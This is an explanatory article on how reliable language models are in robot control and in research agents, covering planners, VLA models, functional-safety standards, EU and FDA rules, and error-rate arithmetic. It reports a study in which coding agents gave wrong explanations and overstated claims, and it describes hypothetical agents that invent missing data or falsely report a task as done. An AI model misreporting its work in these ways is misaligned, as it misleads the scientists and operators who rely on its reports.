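# Reliability of language models in robotics and scientific discovery: requirements, measurement and safeguards

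## What language models do in robots and research, and what reliability means

Reliability is how dependably a system does its task across repeated runs and under the conditions in which people will use it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have worked with the idea for decades. It became a practical question for language models in the 2020s, when roboticists began using them to choose or control a robot's movements, and scientists began using them to search the literature, write analysis code and draft papers. Many of the resulting systems do well in demonstrations, but that does not show whether people can depend on them in everyday use.

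A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate what comes next. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

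Many current models take in images as well as words. Their output is a string of symbols, which can't move a robot arm or run an experiment by itself. Its practical effect depends on what people connect it to, such as a screen, a search engine or a motor controller.

Connecting a language model to a robot is hard because a model that has learned only from text has never observed the results of its own output. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, give the example of a spilled drink in a kitchen. A language model may well suggest that the robot use a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable as text but useless if the kitchen doesn't have one or the robot can't operate it.

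### One instruction through a robot

Language models do two jobs in robots. A *planner* is a language model that chooses which steps a robot should take and leaves the movements to other software. A *vision-language-action (VLA) model* turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into the movements themselves. Given the instruction "put the cup in the sink", a planner might choose the steps "pick up the cup", "go to the sink" and "release the cup", while a VLA model would generate the robot's movements directly.

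SayCan, the planner that Ahn and colleagues built at Google, starts from a fixed library of skills that the robot has already learned, each with a short label such as "find a cup", "pick up the cup" or "go to the sink". The language model does not write a plan freely. The software has it score every label, which gives the probability that this label is a sensible next step for the instruction. A second model, which has learned from earlier attempts, takes the robot's current view and estimates the probability that the skill would succeed from there. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest product:

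chosen skill = the skill that maximizes p(success | current state) × p(label | instruction)

Suppose the language model gives "pick up the cup" a score of 0.6 and "find a cup" 0.3. If no cup is in view, the second model might give "pick up the cup" a 0.05 chance of success and "find a cup" 0.9. The products are 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a cup. The language model alone would have had it try to pick up a cup that wasn't there. The software then adds "find a cup" to the text as a completed step and scores the whole library again. The loop ends when the label "done" has the highest score.

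The multiplication assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, as Ahn and colleagues state. This is about right when a cup slips back onto the counter, but the score has no term for failures that make matters worse, such as a cup breaking on the floor.

Newer planners have more freedom and more feedback. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that breaks a task into steps and calls a VLA model as a tool to carry out each one. The planner also receives continuous video, so it can estimate how far a step has progressed and order a second attempt. In the cup example, it would send the instruction "pick up the cup", check in the video that the gripper holds it, and only then go on to the sink. Hansen and Xu consider knowing when a task is done one of the hardest problems in robotics.

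A VLA model is one kind of *policy*, the learned rule by which a robot chooses its next movement from what it senses. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains that such policies mostly learn by imitation. People steer robots through many tasks, and a neural network learns to map what the sensors recorded to what the operator did. For Google's RT-2, the first model called a VLA, workers steered 13 robots through tasks more than 130,000 times over 17 months, according to *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026).

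RT-2, a VLA model, controls a robot arm in a series of small steps. The software sends it a camera image and a question, such as "What action should the robot take to put the cup in the sink?" The model outputs a short row of whole numbers that stand for the gripper's target position, its rotation and how far it should open. Because the movements are written as numbers, a language model can produce them like any other text. The arm moves a few inches, then the model gets the same question with a new image and outputs another row. This repeats, perhaps dozens of times, until the cup is in the sink.

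*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a more elaborate version from the company Physical Intelligence. A higher-level model first turns the instruction into a subtask, such as "pick up the cup". An image generator can then produce a picture of what the cameras should show a few seconds later, such as the gripper closed around the handle. The main model takes in the text, this picture, up to four camera views and the positions of the robot's joints. A smaller network attached to it outputs a run of 50 movement commands, and the robot carries out the first 15 or 25. Most of the company's robots execute 50 commands a second, so they switch to a new run every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

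The prompt for π0.7 also contains labels such as "quality: 5" and "mistake: false". The training data include clumsy and failed attempts, which people had marked as such, and the labels steer the model towards imitating the good ones. This makes success more likely but can't guarantee that any particular grasp will hold.

Products increasingly combine the two jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* pairs a VLA model with a separate planning model. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid robot with three layers: a slow one for language and goals, a faster one that sets joint targets 200 times a second, and one for balance that runs 1,000 times a second. The upper layer passes its goals down as numerical codes, so a person can't check them by reading them before the robot moves, as they can with SayCan's plan, which is a list of written labels.

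### One question through a research agent

A *research agent* is a language model with tools that carries out several steps of scientific work, such as search, coding, analysis and writing. The survey *AutoResearch AI* (2026) divides that work into five stages: grounding in the literature, hypothesis and planning, experiment and tool use, validation and review, and reporting.

Suppose a chemist wants to know whether a cheaper solvent would give the same yield in a reaction her group runs weekly. The agent writes search queries, a search engine returns papers, and the software copies passages from them into the model's input. The model then writes a summary with citations and uses it to draft a hypothesis that an experiment could refute, such as that the new solvent's yield will be within five percentage points of the current yield. It also drafts a plan with temperatures, controls and a number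 of repeats.

If existing data can answer the question, the agent writes a program, runs it and uses the error messages to revise the code until it works. If the question requires a laboratory experiment, the chemist can carry out the plan herself, or the model can direct the instruments. When the model directs them, it outputs commands for a liquid-handling robot, a heater and an analyser, control software translates the commands into the movements of pumps and valves, and the measurements come back to the model as input. The model is then a planner in the same sense as above.

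The agent then computes the yields, compares the runs and judges whether the difference is larger than the scatter between repeats. Finally, it drafts a report with figures and references. Most readers will see only the report, and they can't tell from it whether a statement is based on twelve clean runs or on no evidence.

*AutoResearch AI* reports that current systems are strong at search, drafting, coding and some bounded kinds of experiment, but much weaker at validating a result, rejecting a poor direction or making the work reproducible. The survey therefore classes even pipelines that run from idea to manuscript as systems whose output people must still verify. In the solvent example, the chemist should worry least about the prose and most about whether the agent would have noticed a contaminated sample.

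### From the first planners to general models

Language models were first used in robots as planners. Ahn and colleagues presented SayCan in April 2022, and in March 2023 Google announced PaLM-E, which took in images and wrote English commands for a smaller model to translate into movement. RT-2 removed the need for the smaller model that July. Also in 2023, Bran and colleagues built ChemCrow, and Boiko and colleagues built Coscientist, two agents that connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to chemical software and sent some of their procedures to automated laboratory equipment. In September 2025, Google opened a robot planning model to all developers, as Byrne and Xia (2025) announced in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*. Physical Intelligence had revealed π0.7 by 20 April 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on it in *Startup cria robô capaz de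 realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026). *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind extended its own VLA line to whole humanoid bodies that July, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the replacement for that version in November. By then, research agents such as The AI Scientist and Agent Laboratory had joined idea, code, experiment and manuscript into one pipeline.

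### Capability, reliability, safety and truthfulness

*Capability* is what a system can do at least some of the time, and developers usually report it as an average success rate. A robot that carries a cup to the sink in a demonstration has shown capability. *Reliability* is how consistently the system succeeds over repeated runs in real conditions, such as when the robot does the task every morning, the cup is wet or chipped, the winter light is different, or a guest says "mug". Repeated runs matter because language models sample their output from a probability distribution, so two attempts from the same starting point can go differently.

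A test of π0.7 shows how large the gap between capability and reliability can be. Physical Intelligence asked the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task with hardly any precedent in its training data. The robot failed on its own but succeeded when a person talked it through the job step by step, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Exame also reports rare successes without guidance. The robot can therefore do the task, but not reliably enough to be left unsupervised. Its success with coaching is also partly due to the coach.

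Although an assembly-line arm that repeats one movement in a fenced, carefully arranged cell has very little capability, a factory can depend on it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that a less capable system can be highly reliable within its limits, and that improving capability does not automatically improve reliability. They also explain why an average success rate hides differences in reliability. Suppose two robots each drop one cup in ten, but one drops only glass cups and the other drops cups at random. The first robot's owner can make it dependable by storing the glass cups elsewhere, but the second robot's owner has no such remedy.

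*Safety* concerns the harm a failure causes. A benchmark may score a robot zero both for leaving a cup on the counter and for swinging it into somebody's face, but only the second failure hurts anyone. Rabanser and colleagues use the word in a similarly narrow sense, for limits on the severity of failures, and make it one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave it out of their overall score because averaging would hide rare catastrophic failures. Keeping safety separate from reliability altogether is clearer, since a robot that never moves is safe but useless.

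*Truthfulness* means stating only what is true or supported, and saying so when support is missing. If the analyser aborts run seven of the solvent experiment, a truthful agent reports eleven yields and one missing value. An agent that fills the gap with a plausible number has produced a *hallucination*, a fluent statement, citation or result that has no basis in fact or in the data. Hallucinations arise partly because language models generate likely continuations, which may not be supported. An agent that fails to find an answer is still truthful if it reports that. Truthfulness matters in robots too. If a planner outputs "done" while the cup lies on the floor, the next step will build on a false report.

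### Where robots and science differ

A robot's arm moves before anyone can review the command, so an error takes effect at once and may be permanent. Agia describes failures in deployment as costly, difficult to diagnose and often irreversible. Many errors are mild, however, and a worker can correct them. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), which opened the company's newest models to outside firms, lists an inside-out garment, an ingredient that would not stay in a scoop and a part that landed in the wrong position. The same announcement shows an autonomous wheel loader filling a dump truck at a commercial site in Utah with no operator inside the machine, where a misplaced movement could be much more serious. How reliable a robot must be depends at least as much on the job as on the model.

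Scientists usually have time to check a result before an error in it harms anyone. The chemist can set the solvent report aside for a month, rerun the analysis or ask a colleague to repeat two of the experiments. Checks are quickest in computing and mathematics, where anyone can run the code or go through the proof again, and slow in biology or medicine. The danger is that no one will check, because a wrong yield, unlike a broken cup, leaves no visible sign of the error. The wrong figure can pass into a review article and then into another group's plans. Since a research agent's first step is to search the literature, one agent's unsupported result may become another's evidence.

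When a model directs laboratory instruments, its mistakes can have immediate physical effects, like any robot's, and can also go unnoticed. If it adds the wrong reagent to a flask and the reaction shows no visible sign of the error, the faulty measurement goes into the report.

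## Setting the requirement for a robot

Before a robot is deployed, someone has to set two limits on how often it may fail. The limit for *dangerous failures*, which can injure someone, needs to be much stricter than the limit for failures that only stop the work, and the two are calculated differently.

### Failures that stop the work

The Chinese company Xiaomi has been testing humanoid robots in its car factory. The first deployment used a VLA model with 4.7 billion parameters, according to Chip.pl (2026). The robots fitted self-tapping nuts on both sides of a body part, at a station where the line allows as little as 76 seconds per cycle. In a three-hour run in March 2026, they succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce*. By July the rate had risen to 98%, one percentage point below that of human workers, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress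 on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026).

These percentages are easier to judge as counts per shift. The cycle time gives the conversion:

cycles per shift = (8 × 3,600 seconds) / 76 seconds ≈ 379

expected failures per shift = 379 × (1 − success rate)

| Success rate | Failures per eight-hour shift | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90.2% (Xiaomi, March) | 37 | 13 minutes |
| 98% (Xiaomi, July) | 7.6 | 63 minutes |
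| 99% (people, approximately) | 3.8 | 2 hours 7 minutes |
| 99.95% | 0.19 | 42 hours |

Xiaomi cut its robot's failures by about four-fifths between March and July. The robot's success rate is still one percentage point below that of people, and Chip.pl points out that this small gap means twice as many failures.

Which of these rates is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose that every failure stops the line for five minutes, and that the plant can afford to lose one minute per shift at this station. It can then accept one failure in five shifts:

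required success rate = 1 − 1 / (5 × 379) ≈ 99.95%

At 98%, the same station would lose about 38 minutes of every shift.

A robot that can recover by itself needs a much lower first-attempt success rate. If it notices nine failures in ten and corrects them within the cycle, only the tenth stops the line, and a first-attempt rate of about 99.5% is enough. Xiaomi has built some of this ability into a second task, sorting the flexible side panels of the centre console. According to Chip.pl, when a panel jams, the robot can sense the resistance, change its position and try again. Workers also recover from their own slips, such as by reaching for another nut after fumbling one, which is probably why a factory can tolerate a human success rate of 99%. The human rate is therefore a poor target for a robot that needs a technician after each failure.

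The more robots a line has, the more reliable each one must be. If a line of ten stations is allowed one stop in five shifts, each robot may cause only one stop in fifty shifts. If the robots cannot recover from failures, each needs a success rate of about 99.995%.

All the Xiaomi figures come from the company. Humanoid Guide notes in *Xiaomi reports 98% success rate for factory humanoid task* that the July announcement gave no cycle time, uptime, level of autonomy or number of parts. The table therefore assumes that the 76-second cycle time from March still held. Xiaomi has also not published how it counts attempts. Parolari (2026) says in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela* that the work still requires human intervention, but nobody outside the company knows how often.

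The choice of what to count can change the reported success rate by several percentage points. Xiaomi's March figure of 90.2% is for fitting nuts on both sides. If the two sides fail independently, that corresponds to about 95% per side, and a company could honestly publish either number. Another manufacturer, AgiBot, claimed 99.99% for a broadcast in which its robots performed 64,828 operations, or three to four per tablet, and helped to produce 17,625 tablets. At that rate, about six operations would have failed. Chip.pl warns against comparing this with Xiaomi's 98%, because the tasks and counting methods differ and AgiBot's figure is for a fleet.

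A buyer who wants a station covered for a whole shift would also have to specify the number of pieces correctly handled per hour, the longest permitted gap and the number of times a person may have to step in, because a robot can run for eight hours without meeting any of these requirements. In November 2026, Xiaomi showed two humanoids sorting console panels for 8 hours and 5 minutes of working time, its longest published run, with two breaks for recharging. One robot dropped a panel, and a third robot picked it up. Innovation Post observes that Xiaomi did not give the length of the breaks, a success rate or the number of human interventions. The last known success rate for this task was 90%, from July.

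### Failures that can injure someone

The second limit belongs to *functional safety*, the branch of engineering that deals with control systems people depend on for their safety. Its general standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Machine builders often use ISO 13849-1, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that applies similar principles to machinery.

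The work starts from a hazard. At a station like Xiaomi's, the arm might move while a worker is refilling the nuts and trap her hand against the car body. Under the method in ISO 13849-1, an engineer answers three questions about that hazard:

- Severity: would the injury heal, or would it be permanent or fatal?
- Exposure: are people in the danger zone rarely and briefly, or often or for long periods?
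- Avoidance: could the person get out of the way in time?

The answers determine the required performance level, which ranges from a (lowest) to e (highest). A crushed hand is a permanent injury and the worker refills the nuts often, so the required level is d if the arm moves slowly enough for her to pull her hand away, and e if it doesn't. If the worst outcome were a bruise, the same exposure would lead to b or c.

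The level applies to a *safety function*, a part of the machine whose job is to prevent that injury, such as a scanner and a circuit that stop the arm when somebody comes close. It does not apply to the robot's success at fitting nuts. Each level corresponds to a band for how often the safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it could not protect the worker if she needed it. IEC 61508 has its own scale, the safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 to 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the two scales line up:

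| Dangerous failures per hour | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 61508 | At the upper limit, one failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none | 10,000 hours |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | SIL 1 | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | SIL 1 | about 330,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | SIL 2 | 1 million hours |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | SIL 3 | 10 million hours |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | none | SIL 4 | 100 million hours |

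IEC 61508 has a second set of bands for functions that have to act no more than once a year. These bands limit the probability of failure per demand, from at most one in ten for SIL 1 to at most one in 10,000 for SIL 4. The table above applies to a robot that shares its station with people every day.

ISO 10218 applies this general method to industrial robots and sets specific duties. The 2025 edition has two parts, one for the robot's maker and one for the integrator who installs it with a gripper, a workpiece and a surrounding cell. The division matters because an arm that can safely carry foam may be lethal carrying a blade. The 2011 edition set a general default of level d for the safety-related parts of the control system. The 2025 edition states the requirements for individual safety functions more explicitly, and level d remains typical for larger robots. The new edition also includes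 the rules for contact between people and robots, which ISO had previously published as a separate specification, and adds cybersecurity requirements where an intrusion could affect safety. ISO 10218 sets no minimum for how often the robot must complete its task.

### Why the two limits are so far apart

Suppose that a robot at the nut station had no separate protection, so that only the policy's good behaviour kept the worker from harm. The policy itself would then have to meet the limit for level d, one dangerous failure in a million hours. At Xiaomi's July rate and a 76-second cycle, the calculation is:

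failures per hour = 47.4 cycles × 0.02 ≈ 0.95

permitted dangerous share = 10⁻⁶ / 0.95 ≈ 1 in 950,000

The robot fails about once an hour, and the requirement allows only about one in a million of those failures to be dangerous. Even if the robot succeeded at 99.95% of tasks and failed only once in 42 hours, the requirement would still allow only about one dangerous failure in every 24,000.

The calculation also underestimates the policy's risk, because it assumes that every dangerous movement shows up as a failed task. A robot can knock a worker's arm aside and still fit the nut, and the log will record a success. A better average success rate is also weak evidence about the share of failures that are dangerous, because a developer may train away the most common fumbles without making the rare violent movement any less frequent.

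Nobody has shown that a VLA model can meet such a limit, and a direct test would take millions of hours. Engineers reach these rates with simpler parts, such as relays and laser scanners, whose failure rates are known. A second channel can take over when the first one breaks, and a self-test can find the fault before anybody depends on the part. A neural network can misjudge a scene unlike those in its training data even when the hardware works perfectly, and a second copy would probably make the same mistake. Manufacturers therefore normally assign safety to separate parts that can limit or stop the robot whatever the model commands.

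### Robots that walk and robots in homes

Cutting the power and applying the brakes works well for an arm bolted to the floor, because the arm stays where it is. But a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO 10218 was developed around fixed arms and does not specify what a safe stop should be for a machine that needs power to stay upright. An ISO working group has therefore been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, a manufacturer of walking robots has to build a safety case from the general standards and its own risk assessment.

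The main standard for robots in homes is ISO 13482, which ISO published in 2014 for personal care robots. It covers mobile servants, devices that assist a person's movements, and robots that carry people. The standard is almost a decade older than the first VLA model, and ISO has been working on a revision that would extend it to service robots generally.

The three questions from ISO 13849-1 can also lead to a stricter requirement in a home. A factory can train its workers and keep everybody else out, but in a kitchen a toddler may be within the robot's reach for hours and can't be expected to step aside. A hazard that requires level d in a factory may therefore require level e at home. The number of robots also matters. A safety function that just meets the limit for level d would fail dangerously about once in 114 years of continuous operation. If a million households each ran a robot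 with one such function for two hours a day, about two of the functions would fail dangerously every day. Most of these failures would injure nobody, since harm also requires a person to be in the way, but a company that plans to sell a million robots has reason to set a stricter limit than the owner of one station.

### What EU law requires of learned safety functions

A manufacturer can also use a learned model as the safety function itself, for example in a camera system that recognises people and slows the arm. The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) has special rules for this case. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation determines who has to check the system, but it doesn't set a failure rate; those come from the standards.

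The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that need third-party assessment, including vehicle lifts. Two others concern machine learning: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure safety functions, and machines with such systems built in. For everything on this list, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, according to the Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). For a second list of products, manufacturers may declare conformity themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

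It is not yet clear what "self-evolving" includes. The term ordinarily suggests a system that keeps learning after it is sold, which many person-detecting networks don't do. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that a model with fixed parameters can also qualify if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. This broader reading is not official, and Intertek has an interest in it because it sells certification. The expert group was still drafting its guide to the regulation in April 2026. A manufacturer that uses a network with fixed parameters in a safety function would be prudent to plan for assessment by a notified body.

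Under the regulation's general principles, as quoted by IBF Solutions, the risk assessment must also include hazards that are foreseeable, at the time of sale, from an intended evolution of the machine's behaviour. A maker who plans to let a robot adapt to its owner's kitchen therefore has to assess the robot both as sold and after it has adapted.

Several industry associations asked to postpone the compulsory assessment of learned safety functions until at least 24 months after the guide settled the topic. The European trade union confederation ETUC opposed the delay. The EU did not include it when amending the Machinery Regulation in July 2026.

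The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed how the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies to machinery. Without it, a robot with a learned safety function would have come under the technical requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Now only a few of the AI Act's articles apply directly to machinery, including the rule that decides which systems are high-risk. The European Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, logs, human oversight, accuracy and the reporting of serious incidents.

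From January 2027 until those additions introduce detailed AI requirements, a learned safety function must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements, and it needs third-party assessment if it counts as self-evolving. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP expects the effect of the additions to depend on how the Commission words them.

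Whether any of this applies to the policy that moves the arm depends on the definition of a safety component, which the Omnibus also rewrote. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Under the explanatory text, systems that serve only automation, convenience or efficiency have no safety function, and a VLA model that fits nuts appears to be one of them. This gives manufacturers a legal reason, as well as the engineering one, to leave protection to conventional parts. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers health and safety. A policy meant only to fit nuts might qualify on that ground, because it could swing a heavy arm into somebody's face and the wording does not clearly exclude it.

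## Setting the requirement for scientific work

Science has no single acceptable error rate for language models, because a mistake that is trivial in one use can be ruinous in another. The requirement depends on what people will do with the output, how much harm an undetected error could do, and how easily someone can check the output.

An invented reference on a private reading list wastes a few minutes of a researcher's time, but one in a US patent application can do much more harm. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, warns that submitting fabricated references without verification breaches the applicant's duty of candour, and that a finding of inequitable conduct can make the issued patent unenforceable.

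A user can calculate the permitted error rate from the number of errors she can tolerate and the share that a check would miss:

permitted error rate = tolerated undetected errors / (number of references × share of errors the check misses)

Suppose a researcher's reading list and a patent application each have 20 references. If the researcher doesn't check her list and can tolerate one invented reference in it, the model can invent at most one reference in 20, or 5%. A patent applicant might tolerate one invented reference in a thousand applications. If nobody checks the references, the model can then invent at most one in 20,000. If a clerk looks up every reference and misses one fake in 20, the limit is one in 1,000.

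### Four uses compared

| Use | What an undetected error costs | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses | Time and money spent on a false idea | Testing the idea, which can take seconds in computing and months in biology |
| Summarising literature | A false belief on which others build | Opening each cited source, often a few minutes per claim |
| Analysing data | A false result that seems to have good evidence behind it | Rerunning the code, which is usually quick, and judging the choice of method, which takes an expert |
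| Directing laboratory equipment | A ruined sample, a false measurement or an injury | Reviewing the commands before they run, since afterwards may be too late |

The acceptable error rate is usually highest for hypotheses, provided that someone tests them before relying on them. A chemist who asks for ten solvents to try loses little if six of them are useless.

A summary needs two limits, one on unsupported statements and one on relevant papers the model omits. Checking the cited sources catches only the unsupported statements. Somebody has to repeat the search to find omitted papers. These omissions matter because one missing trial with a negative result can reverse the conclusion of a medical review.

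In data analysis, a program can run without an error message and still apply the wrong statistical test. *AutoResearch AI* concludes that greater autonomy is more credible where outputs are structured, executable and quick to verify, and less so where claims depend on physical experiments or slow validation. The survey compares scientific fields, but the same difference exists within a single project. The chemist can recompute the solvent yields in a second but may need a week to repeat the reactions.

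### Six demands on a truthful report

Truthfulness is too broad to measure as one quantity. A laboratory can break it into six demands and test each one separately. For the report on the solvent experiment, they are:

- **The cited source exists.** A library catalogue or journal website lists a paper with that title and those authors.
- **The source supports the claim.** If the report cites a paper for an 82% yield, the paper gives that yield for the same reaction and solvent.
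- **The agent ran the reported experiment.** The instrument's log contains every run, with times and raw readings.
- **The analysis matches the method described.** If the report describes a comparison of all valid runs, the code makes that comparison, and the report mentions any other analyses the agent tried.
- **The conclusion follows.** A result at one temperature doesn't support a claim about all temperatures.
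- **The report states its uncertainty.** It gives the scatter between repeats and mentions that run seven is missing.

The fourth demand matters more for an agent than for a person, because an agent can try many analyses in an hour. If each of twenty independent analyses has a 5% chance of showing an effect that isn't there, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A report of only the analysis that showed an effect is misleading even if every number in it is correct.

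An agent can meet some of these demands and fail others within one piece of work. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had coding agents look for a way to distinguish muons from electrons by when their light reaches a simulated detector in ice. In one run, the instructions included a false statement about which particle produces more early light. The agent rejected the statement because its data contradicted it. It then recommended a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and said that the geometry of a muon's track spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, but its own data showed a spread of only 6.7 nanoseconds at the shortest distance. The agent also presented the measure as generally valid, although the pooled data from Eulig's runs show almost no difference between the particles at that distance.

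Eulig counted 7 such cases in 28 runs, where a result that looked right came with a wrong explanation or an overstated claim. The runs all used one simulation, so they can't give a general error rate. But they show why the fifth demand needs its own test, since a scientist who trusts a wrong explanation will use the measure where it doesn't work.

When Eulig gave five agents the formula for a good measure and the physics behind it, all five applied the formula correctly. A system may therefore meet the requirement for carrying out a specified analysis but not the one for making new claims. Eulig proposes separate thresholds, which vary by field, for the result, the explanation and honesty about the evidence. A system that misses any of them would remain a tool, without the trust that scientists give a co-author.

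A requirement also has to specify the unit it applies to, such as each reference or the whole report. If 99% of references are sound and errors are independent, a report with 40 references has a 67% chance (0.99⁴⁰) of containing no bad ones. About a third of such reports would therefore fail a rule that allows no bad references.

### Why rare discoveries demand few false alarms

When a model searches for discoveries, the permitted error rate also depends on how many of the candidates are true. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a system flags 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones:

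true flags = 50 × 0.80 = 40

false flags = 950 × 0.10 = 95

share of flags that are right = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30%

Most of the system's flags are wrong, even though it dismisses nine in ten false hypotheses, because there are 19 false hypotheses for every true one. If it flagged only 1% of the false ones, it would raise 9.5 false flags on average, and about 81% of its flags (40 of 49.5) would be right. Finding more of the true hypotheses would help much less. If the system caught all 50 true hypotheses but still flagged 10% of the false ones, only 34% of its flags (50 of 145) would be right.

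The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of hypotheses that are true, s is the share of true ones that the system flags, and f is the share of false ones that it flags. Solving for f gives the highest false-positive rate that a laboratory can accept. With s at 80%, the results are:

| True hypotheses per 1,000 | Flags right if f = 10% | Flags right if f = 1% | f needed for 95% of flags to be right |
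|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 67% | 95% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 81% | 0.22% |
| 5 | 4% | 29% | 0.02% |

When true hypotheses are ten times rarer, the false-positive rate has to be about ten times lower to keep the same share of true hypotheses among those the model accepts. A model that works well on a list experts have already narrowed down can therefore be nearly useless on an unfiltered one.

Whether a laboratory needs 95% again depends on how it uses the flags. If it tests every flagged hypothesis, 30% may be excellent, because it finds 40 true hypotheses in 135 experiments. That is 3.4 experiments per discovery, compared with 20 if it tested the whole list. If it publishes the flagged hypotheses as findings, it adds 95 false claims to the literature.

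Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a system that never flags anything classifies 950 of the 1,000 hypotheses correctly but discovers nothing. The system with 10% false flags classifies 895 correctly.

In practice, a laboratory will not know in advance that 50 of the hypotheses are true, but it can estimate the number from the share of its earlier candidates that survived testing. It would be prudent to use a lower figure when setting the requirement, since a model's ideas may be more speculative than those the laboratory's staff proposed.

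### How the FDA ties the requirement to the use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, has drafted a procedure for deciding how much evidence a model needs. The draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), applies when a company uses an AI model to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality for a regulatory decision. It excludes drug discovery and any internal work, such as drafting a submission, that doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

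The procedure has seven steps. The company first defines the question that the model will help to answer. Second, it defines the *context of use*, which is the model's exact role and scope, including what other evidence will be used to answer the question. Third, it assesses the model's risk. It then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and any deviations from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context.

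The third step determines how strict the rest must be. Risk combines *model influence*, which is how much the answer rests on the model rather than on other evidence, with *decision consequence*, which is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be. The FDA works through two invented cases:

- Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants a model to pick out low-risk participants, who would go home. The model alone decides, so its influence is high. A participant whom it misjudges could have the reaction far from proper treatment, so the consequence is high too. The overall risk is high.
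- Drug B is an injection, and a model inspects camera images to check how full each vial is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low. The overall risk is medium.

The manufacturer of Drug B has reduced the risk by adding an independent measurement, without improving the model. The added measurement can't reduce the decision consequence, because the FDA rates the decision regardless of how the company uses the model. A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the company has to describe them in more detail, but the draft sets no general error rate.

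A laboratory that applies this procedure to a research agent faces two difficulties. First, the risk rating has no separate factor for how easily someone would notice an error, though the FDA mentions in a footnote that some risk-management tools include one. Such a factor would be useful for language models, because their false statements can be as well written as their true ones. Second, the procedure assumes that a model has a fixed role, but an agent may choose its own methods as it works. The laboratory can partly solve this by assessing each stage, such as the search or the statistical analysis, as a separate context of use.

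The FDA's medical device centre is considering a related approach for generative AI, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026). In a discussion paper from August 2026, the centre proposes to rate a device by how independently it acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong output. It acknowledges that exhaustive testing may be impractical for such devices, and suggests assessing their competence somewhat as clinicians are assessed.

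The FDA's 2025 draft guidance was "still pending finalization" in July 2026, according to Drug Discovery News. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had both left, which made the pace of the agency's AI work uncertain. In November 2026, the FDA (2026) still described advancing a regulatory framework for AI as a key priority. Even a final version would be a recommendation, because FDA guidance doesn't normally bind companies.

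The ICH, the international council in which drug regulators and industry agree common standards, adopted its final M15 guideline on 29 January 2026. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the guideline covers AI models in drug development, and companies should validate these models and describe the limits of their training data. The firm also warns that, under existing law, false AI-generated data in an FDA submission may count as a material misrepresentation even if the company didn't intend to deceive.

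### When the model controls chemicals and instruments

*Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) puts systems that combine AI with robotic laboratory equipment in a separate category because they act in the physical world. Their errors can produce heat, pressure or toxic gas before anyone reads a report. As with factory robots, errors that can injure someone need a much stricter limit than errors that only spoil the work.

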